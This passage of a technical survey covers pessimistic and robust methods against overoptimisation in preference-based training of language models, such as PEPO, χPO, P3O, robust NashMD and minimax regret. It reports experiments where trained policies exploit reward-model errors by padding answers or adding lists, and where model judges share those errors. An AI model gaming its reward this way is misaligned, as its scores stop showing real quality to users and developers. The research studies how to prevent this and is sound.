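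The method computes κ from a graph that links responses people have compared, so a response with few or only indirect links gets a large penalty. If rewards are bounded and comparisons connect all the responses in a finite list, the ranges contain the true rewards with high probability, and each average score is then a valid lower bound. But independent ranges can make the method too cautious, and it may do worse than the baseline because its pessimism is absolute rather than relative. For language models, the method replaces κ with a score based on the model's own margin between two responses, and the theorem does not cover that score.

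### An ensemble in place of the set

The lowest prediction from an *ensemble*, a collection of separately trained models, can approximate the minimum over the plausible set. But a few models cover only a few points of that set, so their lowest prediction may lie above the true minimum even if every model fits the data well enough to belong to the set. Models with the same architecture and data may also all overrate the same response.

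*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* makes such an ensemble pessimistic enough to prove a theorem about it. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one DPO-style policy on each. A small shift in the loss lowers the estimated lead of each winning response. In the theorem, for example, six wins out of ten count roughly as six out of twelve.

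By the DPO identity, each policy π_ℓ implies a reward for every response. PEPO takes the lowest of these rewards for each response and finds the best policy for the result under a KL penalty. Leaving out a constant for each policy, this policy has a simple form:

π_out(y) is proportional to the smallest of π₁(y), …, π_L(y).

Suppose two policies give three responses with probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.05, 0.35). Taking the smaller probability for each response gives 0.60, 0.05 and 0.10, which become 0.80, 0.07 and 0.13 when rescaled to sum to 1. The combined policy raises the probability of the first response, on which the two policies agree.

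A language model has too many possible responses to add up the minima over all of them, but *rejection sampling* makes this unnecessary. The developer draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum for that response divided by the probability that policy gives it. In the example, the developer accepts 75% of draws. Sampling takes much longer when the policies have little probability in common. Policies that share 98% of their probability at each token may share less than 2% over a 200-token response.

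The theorem concerns a finite list of prompts and responses under the Bradley-Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, PEPO's shortfall against any target policy, measured by reward minus the KL penalty, is at most of order

√(C e^R S A² / N),

leaving out logarithms and powers of R. Here S is the number of prompts, A the number of responses, N the number of comparisons, R the range of the rewards and C a coverage coefficient for the target alone.

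L has to be at least (7/2) ln(SA²/δ). The constant 7/2 is consistent with the following argument. If each of L independent estimates has at least a one-in-four chance of not being too high, the lowest is too high with probability at most (3/4)^L. With L of this size, that probability is below δ/(SA²), so the chance that the lowest estimate is too high for at least one of the SA² combinations of a prompt and two responses is below δ. With a larger L, each policy learns from less data and is less accurate, so the paper recommends the smallest L that ensures pessimism.

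These numbers are far too large for a developer to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, the formula requires about 15,000 policies, while two or three work well in the paper's language-model experiments. The paper also converts Liu and colleagues' bound to the same finite setting, with the data policy as the baseline. Under their bound, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to C⁴e^(4R)SA, compared with Ce^R SA² for PEPO. PEPO's bound is therefore lower only if there are fewer than about C³e^(3R) responses. For C = 10 and R = 2, this is about 400,000, far fewer than a language model can produce.

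Another difficulty is that DPO determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. PEPO therefore puts the policies on a common scale by averaging each one's implied rewards over responses to the same prompt in the other subsets. If the data contain only one comparison per prompt, the other subsets have no such responses. The (3/4)^L argument also requires independence, but the policies' errors may be correlated because the policies start from the same pretrained model, even though their comparisons differ.

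The large-scale experiments use a faster version that takes the minimum at each token and rescales before choosing the next one. This avoids rejected drafts, but it produces a different distribution over whole responses, so the theorem no longer applies. It still has to run all L policies to generate text. Neither version produces a single trained network, so PEPO is suitable as a last training stage but not as a starting point for further training.

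## What have experiments with language models shown?

The methods that developers can run on a language model lack most of the theoretical guarantees, so only experiments can show whether they help. Most experiments train a policy for a long time against a model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether the responses got better or worse.

### Training for longer without getting worse

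Early tests trained the policy on a cautious combination of scores from an ensemble of reward models. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduced overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that it did not eliminate the problem. Gupta and colleagues describe the success of pessimistic reward methods up to that point as modest.

They tested P3O and its reward-based form, PRPO, on two tasks. In one, a 770-million-parameter policy summarised Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR, with preference and reward models of three billion parameters. In the other, an 8-billion-parameter assistant continued conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, with preference and reward models of the same size. They compared three methods without pessimism:

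- DPO
- REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which here maximises the fitted reward minus a KL penalty
- Nash-EMA, a method from Munos and colleagues that trains a policy against a moving average of its own past versions.

P3O uses the same kind of rival as Nash-EMA, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of pessimism.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, compared each policy's responses with those of the reference policy. On summarisation, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates than all three baselines and kept them over 20,000 training steps. Of the baselines, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA levelled off at lower win rates, and DPO got substantially worse with longer training. P3O also did better than PRPO, and Gupta and colleagues take this result as evidence for general preference models.

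The fitted models instead ranked REINFORCE above the pessimistic methods. With a weak penalty (β of 0.01 or 0.001), REINFORCE's predicted win rate stayed close to 1 while its results as judged by Gemini kept getting worse. On summarisation, DPO did best with a β of 1 and REINFORCE with a β of 0.1. The pessimistic methods used only 0.00001, so the KL penalty can hardly explain their stability. It is less clear how far these methods moved from the reference policy. According to the main text, REINFORCE stayed closer to it on summarisation than P3O and PRPO did, but according to an appendix caption, the pessimistic methods stayed closer.

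Gupta and colleagues tried giving the data policy a mixing weight of up to 0.5 but settled on zero, so these runs do not test the restriction on rivals that motivated P3O.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* reports a similar pattern for four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose during the first few epochs (passes over the data) and then dropped sharply. PEPO, the ensemble of DPO-style policies, stayed ahead of DPO throughout. For two of the models, the paper also compares PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus an imitation term. PEPO beat both, and its best win rates against the initial model were 76.1% and 87.2%. However, the comparison puts χPO at a disadvantage because its guarantee requires training responses from the reference policy, and these came from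 a pool of other models. According to the paper, the gap should be smaller where that condition holds.

The large-scale runs use PEPO's faster token-by-token version. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, the exact version won 72.7% of comparisons after one epoch and the faster one won 67.8%. After three epochs, the figures were 69.1% and 65.3%. The approximation therefore lowers the win rate by a few points. Even the exact version may get slightly worse with more training, although its drop is only about one and a half standard errors.

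In Huang and colleagues' experiments on TL;DR, χPO had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8% at standard settings. With a weak penalty and four epochs of training, χPO still reached 51.6%, while DPO fell to 0.5%. These results suggest that χPO protects a developer who picks a bad penalty or trains for too long, but offers little to one who picks well. Well-tuned DPO also does better than badly tuned χPO. Picking well takes some effort because the loss on held-out comparisons is an unreliable guide to when to stop training, so the developer has to generate responses and have them judged.

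Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested a reward model made pessimistic with PET. On TL;DR, they sampled several summaries per post and kept the one with the highest reward. The win rate against human-written summaries was 32.0% with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one, still well short of parity. They then trained a policy on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data distribution, yet in general it matched or beat DPO, χPO and Liu and colleagues' RPO. This supports the argument that distance from the data is a poor measure of risk.

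### Longer answers and more lists

If longer answers tend to win in the data, a fitted model may reward length itself, and a policy can then easily raise its score by padding its answers. The same can happen with formatting, such as bulleted lists.

In Gupta and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote answers about 40 to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly every answer as a list, and Nash-EMA more than half of them. P3O and PRPO used lists at a rate much closer to that in the data, although their answers were also longer than the recorded ones. On summarisation, all three baselines wrote summaries much longer than those in the dataset, while P3O and PRPO converged to the average length of the summaries people had preferred. This fits P3O's design, which penalises responses that a policy starts to give more often.

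Gemini did not always rate the longer answers lower. On helpfulness, Nash-EMA's win rate against the reference policy was similar to P3O's, and it was the only baseline that P3O and PRPO failed to beat in direct comparisons. Gupta and colleagues explain that Gemini, like the training model, favored long answers with many lists. When they changed the instructions so that the judge preferred answers that were helpful "but not overly verbose", P3O and PRPO won by a wide margin.

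The reversal shows how much the ranking depends on one phrase in the judge's instructions. The result was predictable, since the new phrase targeted a known difference between the methods. Neither version of the instructions establishes which answers users would prefer. The summarisation result has a similar weakness. The instructions there described the judge as a rater "who prefers very short and high quality summaries", and this request for brevity may explain some of the pessimistic methods' lead.

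In one of the published samples, a woman who had a baby a year ago has barely run since and now gets pain in her pelvis and knees when she tries. Nash-EMA's summary mentions the baby, but the short summaries from P3O and PRPO leave it out, although a reader giving advice would want to know. REINFORCE's longer summary wrongly has her jogging for the year and a half in which she had stopped. Gupta and colleagues picked these samples by hand, so the samples illustrate differences in style but do not measure quality.

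### When preferences differ from those used in training

Ahmed and colleagues test a different kind of protection, against judges (people or models) whose preferences differ from those the policy was trained on. Their baseline, NashMD, aims for a policy that no rival can beat under the training preferences when both are subject to a KL penalty.

They began with 60 small games, each with three responses in a cycle. One preference in each cycle was barely above one half, between 0.515 and 0.54, and the other two were between 0.75 and 0.90. For each policy they calculated the worst-case value over all preference functions within a given radius, including the KL penalties. When the test radius matched the training radius, the robust policy beat NashMD in all 60 games:

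| Radius | Average gain in worst-case value | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.049 | 97% |

Robust policies can do worse than NashMD when preferences change less than expected. The policy trained for a radius of 0.4 did worse than NashMD in every game at a test radius of 0.05, and in three-quarters of the games at 0.10. The policy trained for 0.2 also did worse than NashMD on average at 0.05. When preferences don't change, NashMD is the best policy by definition, so any robust policy that differs from it has a lower worst-case value.

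Lowering a preference from 0.75 to 1/2 requires a radius of only 0.14, and a radius of 0.4 lets the adversary reverse any single preference below about 0.87. That covers roughly four-fifths of the range from which Ahmed and colleagues drew the two strong preferences in each game, though they describe these preferences as too strong for the adversary to reverse. This may help explain why the policy trained for a radius of 0.4 was so cautious.

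Their next experiment used 8,000 opening sentences from film reviews, with eight machine-written continuations for each. Scoring rules simulated three groups of annotators, who liked detailed, concise or balanced text, and the nominal preferences were an equal mixture of the three. Ahmed and colleagues then sampled 600 altered preference functions and counted those under which the robust policy beat NashMD at least half the time. Across five training radii and five test radii, the share ranged from 77% to 99%.

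This measure flatters the robust policy. An exact copy of NashMD would score 100%, because a policy is preferred to its own copy exactly half the time. The measure also ignores the size of each win. The highest shares occurred for the smallest changes in preferences, where robustness should matter least. If NashMD has solved its penalised game exactly, then under the nominal preferences p° the robust policy π_R and the NashMD policy π_N satisfy

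p°(π_R, π_N) ≤ 1/2 + β [KL(π_R‖π₀) − KL(π_N‖π₀)].

The robust policy can therefore win under the nominal preferences only by moving further from the reference policy than NashMD does. Some of its advantage in this experiment may come from that extra distance rather than from better protection.

The third experiment trained language models to write TL;DR summaries. One set of runs took its nominal preferences from PairRM, a model that reads both summaries before comparing them, and another set used a Bradley-Terry model. Three larger language models then compared the robust policy's summaries with NashMD's on 1,000 posts. The robust policy's win rates were:

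| Nominal preferences | Policy | Radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Qwen, 1.5B | 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| PairRM | Qwen, 1.5B | 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | Qwen, 1.5B | 0.01 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 76.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | Qwen, 1.5B | 0.05 | 57.4% | 59.3% | 56.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | Gemma, 2B | 0.01 | 54.2% | 51.8% | 46.2% |
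| Bradley-Terry | Gemma, 2B | 0.05 | 64.0% | 72.0% | 58.3% |

With PairRM, the robust policy won in five of six cases. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points, so the full table shows 13 clear wins, four ties and one clear loss.

Unlike NashMD, the robust method trains a separate rival and changes the preferences. The table has no run with a trained rival and fixed preferences, which would separate the effects of these two changes. The radius provides partial evidence, because raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 strengthens only the change in preferences. This increase improved the win rate in seven of nine comparisons.

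In this experiment, Ahmed and colleagues also checked PairRM for circular preferences on 1,000 sets of three summaries and found cycles in only 1.4% of them. The closest Bradley-Terry model differed from PairRM by an average of 3.1 percentage points per pair. A single score for each summary would therefore have represented PairRM's preferences fairly well on this task, though people's preferences could be more circular.

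### Tests with a known right answer

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics or logic problem, so no judge is needed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used such problems to study best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. As N grows, the reward model becomes more likely to pick a response that it has scored too highly.

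Their method subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each reward. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When its prediction for a new response is far off, the response is probably unusual and gets a large penalty. They trained this network only on responses to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

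| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Selection by reward alone got worse on all three sets as N grew, and on BIG-Bench Hard it ended with almost no correct answers. The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. These gains are measured in correct answers, so they cannot come from a judge's preference for a particular style.

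The last row complicates the interpretation, because on two of the three sets the best rule ignored the reward and chose the response with the smallest penalty, meaning the most typical one. The reward model was evidently a poor guide to those tasks. The network learned what is typical from the language model's own output, not from the reward model's training data, so its penalty resembles a penalty for leaving the reference policy more than a worst case over plausible rewards. The penalty does use information about the reward model, however. On GSM8K at N = 512, a network that predicted the reward model's features reached 81.0%, while one that predicted random features reached at most 74.9%.

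Xu and colleagues also ran a test without a model judge, using IMDB film reviews for which the true reward was available. The policy trained on their pessimistic reward earned a significantly higher true reward than the baselines. This is more direct evidence against overoptimisation than a win rate from a model judge, although the task is much simpler than conversation.

### What a model judge cannot settle

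A policy that exploits an error in the fitted model will still score well with a judge that makes the same error. Gemini's initial preference for Nash-EMA's long answers is a likely example. PEPO's evaluation could have a similar problem, because GPT-4 wrote some of the training responses and is also AlpacaEval's usual judge. If GPT-4 favours text like its own, training on those responses would raise the win rate even if people saw no improvement. DPO's win rate would be affected too, so the size of the win rates is more doubtful than the gap between PEPO and DPO.

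Gupta and colleagues also used Gemini's verdicts to choose the settings for every method, then reported results from the same judge. For the pessimistic methods on summarisation, they tried seven weights for the penalty on the preference model, two learning rates and five mixing weights. For each baseline, they tried seven values of β. Trying more settings gives a method more chances to score well with the judge by luck.

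Using several judges helps, but they often disagree. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 preferred one robust policy's summaries 70.8% of the time, while Nemotron 3 preferred them 49.2% of the time. Judges can also accept plain mistakes. In one post, a woman's boyfriend says that they should break up, but in NashMD's summary, she is the one who wants to. Two judges counted this as an error, but DeepSeek-R1 called it arguably a reasonable inference and chose that summary. The order of the two summaries may also affect the judgments. Gupta and colleagues asked for each judgment in both orders to cancel this effect, but Ahmed and colleagues do not mention doing so when they describe their protocol.

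The disagreement between judges also bears on whether the plausible set contains the true preference function. A preference function whose average KL divergence from PairRM is at most 0.01 can differ from it by at most √(0.01/2), or 0.07, in its average preference over the same comparisons. This follows from Pinsker's inequality. Any two members of the set can then differ by at most 0.14. The verdicts of DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron 3 on the policy trained with that radius differ by 0.216, which is more than sampling error can explain. If the radius applies to these comparisons, at least one of the two judges lies outside the set, and the guarantee says nothing about its verdict. (In training, the radius applied to comparisons with the policy's trained rival instead of NashMD.)

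None of these six studies tests a theoretical bound on a language model. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work, and each of their three experiments uses a different variant of the algorithm they analyse. Gupta and colleagues' training objective is an upper bound on the worst case, so it provides no lower bound to test.

A developer could test the floor directly against a fixed rival. The developer would calculate a floor for the new policy, such as 0.55, and then ask people to compare its responses with the rival's on new prompts. A thousand comparisons would measure the true preference to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a floor well above the true value.

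## When is the worst case a poor guide?

The worst-case rule can mislead a developer in two ways. If the plausible set P does not contain the true preference function p\*, the calculated floor may be too high. If P is very wide, the floor is valid but so low that the developer keeps the old policy even when a new one would probably be much better.

### A set that misses the truth

A near miss does little harm. Suppose P has a member q that differs from p\* by at most *a* on every pair of responses. The averages q(π, μ) and p\*(π, μ) then also differ by at most *a*, so

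p\*(π, μ) ≥ q(π, μ) − *a* ≥ w(π) − *a*

for every policy π and every rival μ, where w(π) is the worst-case preference over P. The floor therefore falls by at most *a*, and a policy that the rule chose over a copyable rival still wins at least 1/2 − *a* of the time. Without such a member there is no guarantee. If every model in P puts B's preference over A between 0.55 and 0.75 and the true value is 0.20, the floor of 0.55 is wrong by 0.35, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

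One possible cause is a radius that is too small. More labels help with this, because the best fit and the models close to it approach p\* on the pairs that people compare. More labels do not help if the class of candidates is too narrow. For rewards, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, measure this problem by the best candidate's largest error over all prompts and responses, which corresponds to *a*. They note that this error can remain even with unlimited, noiseless data. In the three-person cycle described earlier, every Bradley-Terry model puts at least one of the true preferences of 2/3 at 1/2 or below, an error of at least 1/6. The closest model predicts a tie for every pair. A developer who trusts it and takes B as the rival may switch to C, which beats B only a third of the time, 1/6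 below the predicted 1/2.

More data can even remove the best candidate from P. Suppose people compare A with B many times but never compare C with D, and the true preference is 0.60 for A over B and for C over D. One candidate predicts 0.65 for both pairs. Another predicts 0.60 for A over B but 0.10 for C over D. The second fits the data better, by an average of 0.0054 in log-likelihood per comparison. The radius derived earlier for a million candidates allows a total loss of fit of 16.8, which the first candidate exceeds after about 3,100 comparisons on average. P then excludes the first candidate, which is nearly right on both pairs, and keeps the second, which is badly wrong about C and D.

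To keep the first candidate, the developer would have to let the permitted loss of fit grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, and the ranges for well-tested pairs would then never shrink to a point. Hong and colleagues' main guarantees, which concern a learner that collects its own data, similarly require the size of the misspecification as an input, which a developer rarely knows. Starting from a powerful pretrained network does not rule out misspecification because, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out, fitting a linear layer on top of a frozen network does not make the true reward linear in the network's features.

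### Errors that every model shares

When an ensemble of separately trained models stands in for P, its lowest prediction avoids a mistake only if at least one model does. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that correctly predicts a low preference for a certain kind of wrong answer. An ensemble of five independent runs has a 41% chance of containing such a model, and an ensemble of twenty has an 88% chance. If no run produces such a model, making the ensemble larger doesn't help.

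*Helping or Herding?* (2023), the ensemble study by Eisenstein and colleagues, attributes the remaining overoptimisation to such shared errors. Ensembles were more robust when their members used different random seeds throughout training, including pretraining, than when the seeds differed only in the final stage.

Disagreement within an ensemble is a poor warning of this problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J models whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of the models' average score has variance

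σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

while the expected variance of the scores around that average is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, provided the models have no separate biases for the prompt. For five models:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 σ² | 0.80 σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.92 σ² | 0.08 σ² |

The less accurate ensemble shows a tenth of the disagreement. Adding models does not help much, because at a correlation of 0.5 the average of a hundred models is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

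Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. Suppose three models score a response at 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. Its true quality may be 4.1, or it may be 1.1 with every model about three points too high. The minimum score of 4.0 is a valid floor only in the first case. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers. Measuring the shared error requires two outside judges whose mistakes are independent, because a single judge's random mistakes look like an error common to all the models. Afrin and Shihab recommend judges of different kinds, such as a program and a separate language model.

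*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) analyses a policy trained on the average of n reward models from independent runs of the same process. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's expected reward, at a rate of 1/√n. If the expected reward is biased, the ensemble converges to the biased policy. A weak KL penalty (small β) magnifies the bias, because an error in a response's reward multiplies that response's weight by exp(error/β). At β = 0.1, if every model overrates one response by 0.5, the policy gives it about 150 times the weight it should have relative to the others.

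### People who differ and people who change

The true preference function is an average over people, so a guarantee about it can hold even when one group prefers the old policy. Suppose 80% of users prefer a new policy to the old one 70% of the time, and the other 20% prefer it only 10% of the time. The average is 0.58. More labels narrow the plausible range around 0.58. That figure is correct for a randomly chosen user, but the minority would still choose the old policy 90% of the time.

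Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their KL ball can represent differences between groups of annotators. To include the minority's preference in this example, the ball would need a radius of 0.51 for this one comparison, ten times the largest radius in their language-model experiments. A developer who knows which group each label came from can do better by building a separate plausible set P_g for each group g and choosing the policy that attains

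max over π of min over g and over p in P_g of p(π, μ).

A copy of μ scores 1/2 in every group, so the chosen policy is at least as good as μ for every group, provided each set contains that group's true preferences. But this guarantee leads to more copying of μ. Small groups supply few labels, which can leave a wide range of possible preferences, and a wide range for even one group can block a change that every group would welcome.

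Preferences can also change after people have supplied the labels. If no preference changes by more than *a*, the inequality above still applies and the floor falls by at most *a*. Only new labels can show how much preferences have changed. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies a learner with several imperfect sources of labels and limits their total deviation from an ideal labeller. Its upper and lower bounds on the learner's loss depend on that limit in the same way, so no method can avoid the extra loss from large deviations.

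### Labels that reward what looks good

The worst case can be a poor guide to quality even when the model predicts raters' labels perfectly. Suppose raters do not check facts and prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 70% of the time. After 10,000 comparisons, the plausible range for that rate is about 69% to 71%. If the old policy gives the right answer, the worst-case rule replaces it with the wrong one and correctly guarantees that raters will prefer the change. More labels from the same raters would only make this guarantee more precise, so the developer needs raters who check facts.

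Rewarding a misleading feature does not always lower quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* implies that, under a KL penalty, the damage depends on how the feature varies with quality among the reference policy's responses. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to sound confident, rewarding confidence changes the tone without making the answers less accurate, but if wrong answers sound more confident on average, training shifts probability towards them.

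### When caution costs too much

Sets at the other extreme assume the worst about everything the data don't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one pessimistic update in offline reinforcement learning amounts to giving every action missing from the log the lowest possible reward. The learner then underestimates good policies and so rules them out, which Xu and colleagues call over-pessimism.

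Suppose two preference functions, world 1 and world 2, remain plausible. A copy of the rival scores 0.50 in both. A new policy would score 0.90 in world 1 and 0.45 in world 2. A policy's regret in each world is how far it scores below the better of these two policies in that world.

| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the rival | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
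| Bold policy | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bold 89% of the time, copy otherwise | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The worst-case rule copies the rival, giving up a possible gain of 0.40 in world 1 to avoid a possible loss of 0.05 in world 2, no matter how unlikely world 2 is. Minimax regret instead uses the bold policy with probability x and copies the rival otherwise. The regret is then 0.40(1 − x) in world 1 and 0.05x in world 2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89.

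*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in choices between treatments, following work by Manski in 2004. If the data do not settle which treatment is better, randomising balances the regret from the two possible mistakes. This rule differs from pessimism relative to a rival because its benchmark is the best alternative rather than a reference policy. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes, the best alternative changes with the model, whereas a reference policy stays the same.

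The worst-case rule suits a developer who has promised that an update will not make things worse, or who cannot undo a bad one. Under minimax regret, users in world 2 would prefer the old policy 54% of the time. That is acceptable if missed gains matter as much as losses, or if the developer can detect the problem and switch back. Often the best response is to collect more labels. Here, thirty direct comparisons between the bold policy and the rival would identify the right world at least 95% of the time.

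Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose the developer must commit to one policy without randomising. Between the two policies above, minimax regret picks the bold one. Now add a third policy that scores 0.10 in world 1 and 0.95 in world 2. The largest regret becomes 0.45 for copying, 0.50 for the bold policy and 0.80 for the new policy, so the developer switches to copying. The worst-case rule avoids this problem because it gives each policy a score that doesn't depend on the other options.

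Xu and colleagues argue that adding a KL penalty to an already pessimistic score can make over-pessimism worse. Suppose a response has a worst-case preference of 0.70 over the rival, but the reference policy gives it only once in a million times. If every other response scores 0.50 and the penalty weight β is 0.05, the best penalised policy gives this response only about 55 times in a million.

### Regret in language-model training

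Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested minimax regret on a language model. For each prompt, an adversary may change the fitted rewards by a total of δ over all responses. The worst-case reward of a policy is then its average fitted reward minus δ times its largest single probability. The penalty is the same whichever response has that probability, so the best policy divides its answers equally among a few top responses. The worst-case regret is instead

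δ + max over y of [r̂(y) − δπ(y)] − (average fitted reward of π).

Worst-case regret is high if π rarely gives a response with a high fitted reward. With δ = 0.5 and fitted rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the worst-case reward rule gives each of the first two responses half the time. The regret rule gives the first response 70% of the time and the second 30%.

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case rule if the fitted model ranks all responses correctly. But overoptimisation causes harm when the model ranks a bad response at the top. If the true rewards of the first two responses were 0 and 1, the regret rule would earn 0.3 and the worst-case rule would earn 0.5.

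In their experiments, a 500-million-parameter model trained against a small reward model, and a larger reward model measured the true improvement. The highest improvement each method reached, averaged over five runs, was:

| Method | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard method with no robustness | 1.27 |
| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble average minus a variance penalty | 1.00 |
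| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The full version of minimax regret increases δ as the policy moves away from its starting point and spreads the adversary's changes over several responses. Without these two additions, it did worse than GRPO. Wang and colleagues also chose settings with the help of the larger reward model that supplied the final scores. Worst-case reward does not compare the policy with a rival, so its low result is evidence against absolute pessimism. The experiment does not show how a worst-case advantage over a fixed rival would have performed.

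### Averages, risk and the minimum

A developer who can assign probabilities to the plausible models can average over them. In the two-world example, the bold policy has the higher average as soon as world 1 has a probability above 1/9. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging and taking the minimum are the two ends of one scale. An adversary may change the weights on the models' scores, at a price of τ per unit of KL divergence. A response with scores r then receives

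−τ log(average of exp(−r/τ)).

Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. When τ is very large, the formula gives a value close to the average of 1.2. It gives −0.46 at τ = 1 and −1.60 at τ = 0.25, and it approaches the minimum of −2 as τ approaches zero.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the average minus a penalty that developers already use, the variance divided by 2τ. But for the ten scores above, this gives −3.9 at τ = 0.25, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because little about the distribution beyond its average and variance can be estimated from a handful of models. With five models, even the variance has a typical error of 71%. The researchers consider the plain average sufficient under a strong KL penalty and the minimum suitable when the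 reward model could be wrong in almost any way.

Caution about which model is true differs from caution about bad outcomes under a single model. Suppose one policy beats the rival 60% of the time on every prompt, while another wins 75% of the time on four-fifths of the prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average preference of 0.60 over the rival, so the worst-case rule treats them alike if p\* is known. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The developer can apply this measure to prompts, groups of annotators or the rival's responses, though the paper's theory concentrates on the rival's responses.

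This game is symmetric enough for a policy to train against itself, which is not possible when an adversary also picks the preference function. In experiments, the risk-sensitive policies were safer, with no statistically significant drop in win rate. But the method relies on one preference model, so it does not protect against a response that this model overrates in every comparison.

### Choosing the model before the policy

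Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, distinguish two kinds of pessimism. Policy-centred pessimism is the worst-case rule, which scores each policy under its own least favourable model. Value-centred pessimism first finds the model whose best policy earns the least, then follows that policy. The two can differ sharply, as in this version of their example:

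| | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The best action earns 1 under model 1 and 0.51 under model 2. Value-centred pessimism therefore adopts model 2 and chooses y, which earns nothing if model 1 is true. Policy-centred pessimism chooses x and loses at most 0.02.

That comparison assumes a single fixed action. The worst-case rule also does badly if the policy may randomise. It then chooses x and y half the time each, because this earns 0.50 under both models, while always choosing x earns 0.49 in its worst case. Compared with always choosing x, the mixture earns 0.50 less under model 1 and only 0.01 more under model 2. Minimax regret would choose x 98% of the time. The paper's method is a form of minimax regret that gives less weight to models that conflict with the rest of the plausible set.

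Some methods for language models also find the worst-case reward before choosing the policy. The derivation that adds an imitation term to DPO does this, and under its conditions, which include a KL penalty, both kinds of pessimism select the same policy.

The paper also proves that a small plausible set can contain the truth without showing which policy is safe. The proof uses four candidate functions, each giving the value of an action if the learner acts optimally afterwards, and data that cover the best policy well. Two situations may have the same optimal value even though, in one of them, reaching it requires an action that the data never include. If the first choices leading to these situations differ in reward by only Δ, the learner may need on the order of 1/Δ² samples to tell the choices apart, and the wrong choice reduces the value by far more than Δ. A set of preference functions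 for single responses avoids this problem because each function in it gives a value for every policy, not only the best one.

### Older relatives of the rule

In economics, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied the same kind of caution in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). They considered a person who knows how much each outcome is worth but cannot settle on one probability distribution over the possible states. The person keeps a closed, convex set C of distributions and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over C. In the present problem, a state is a candidate preference function p, and the payoff from policy π is p(π, μ). If C contains every distribution over P, the lowest expected payoff is the worst-case preference.

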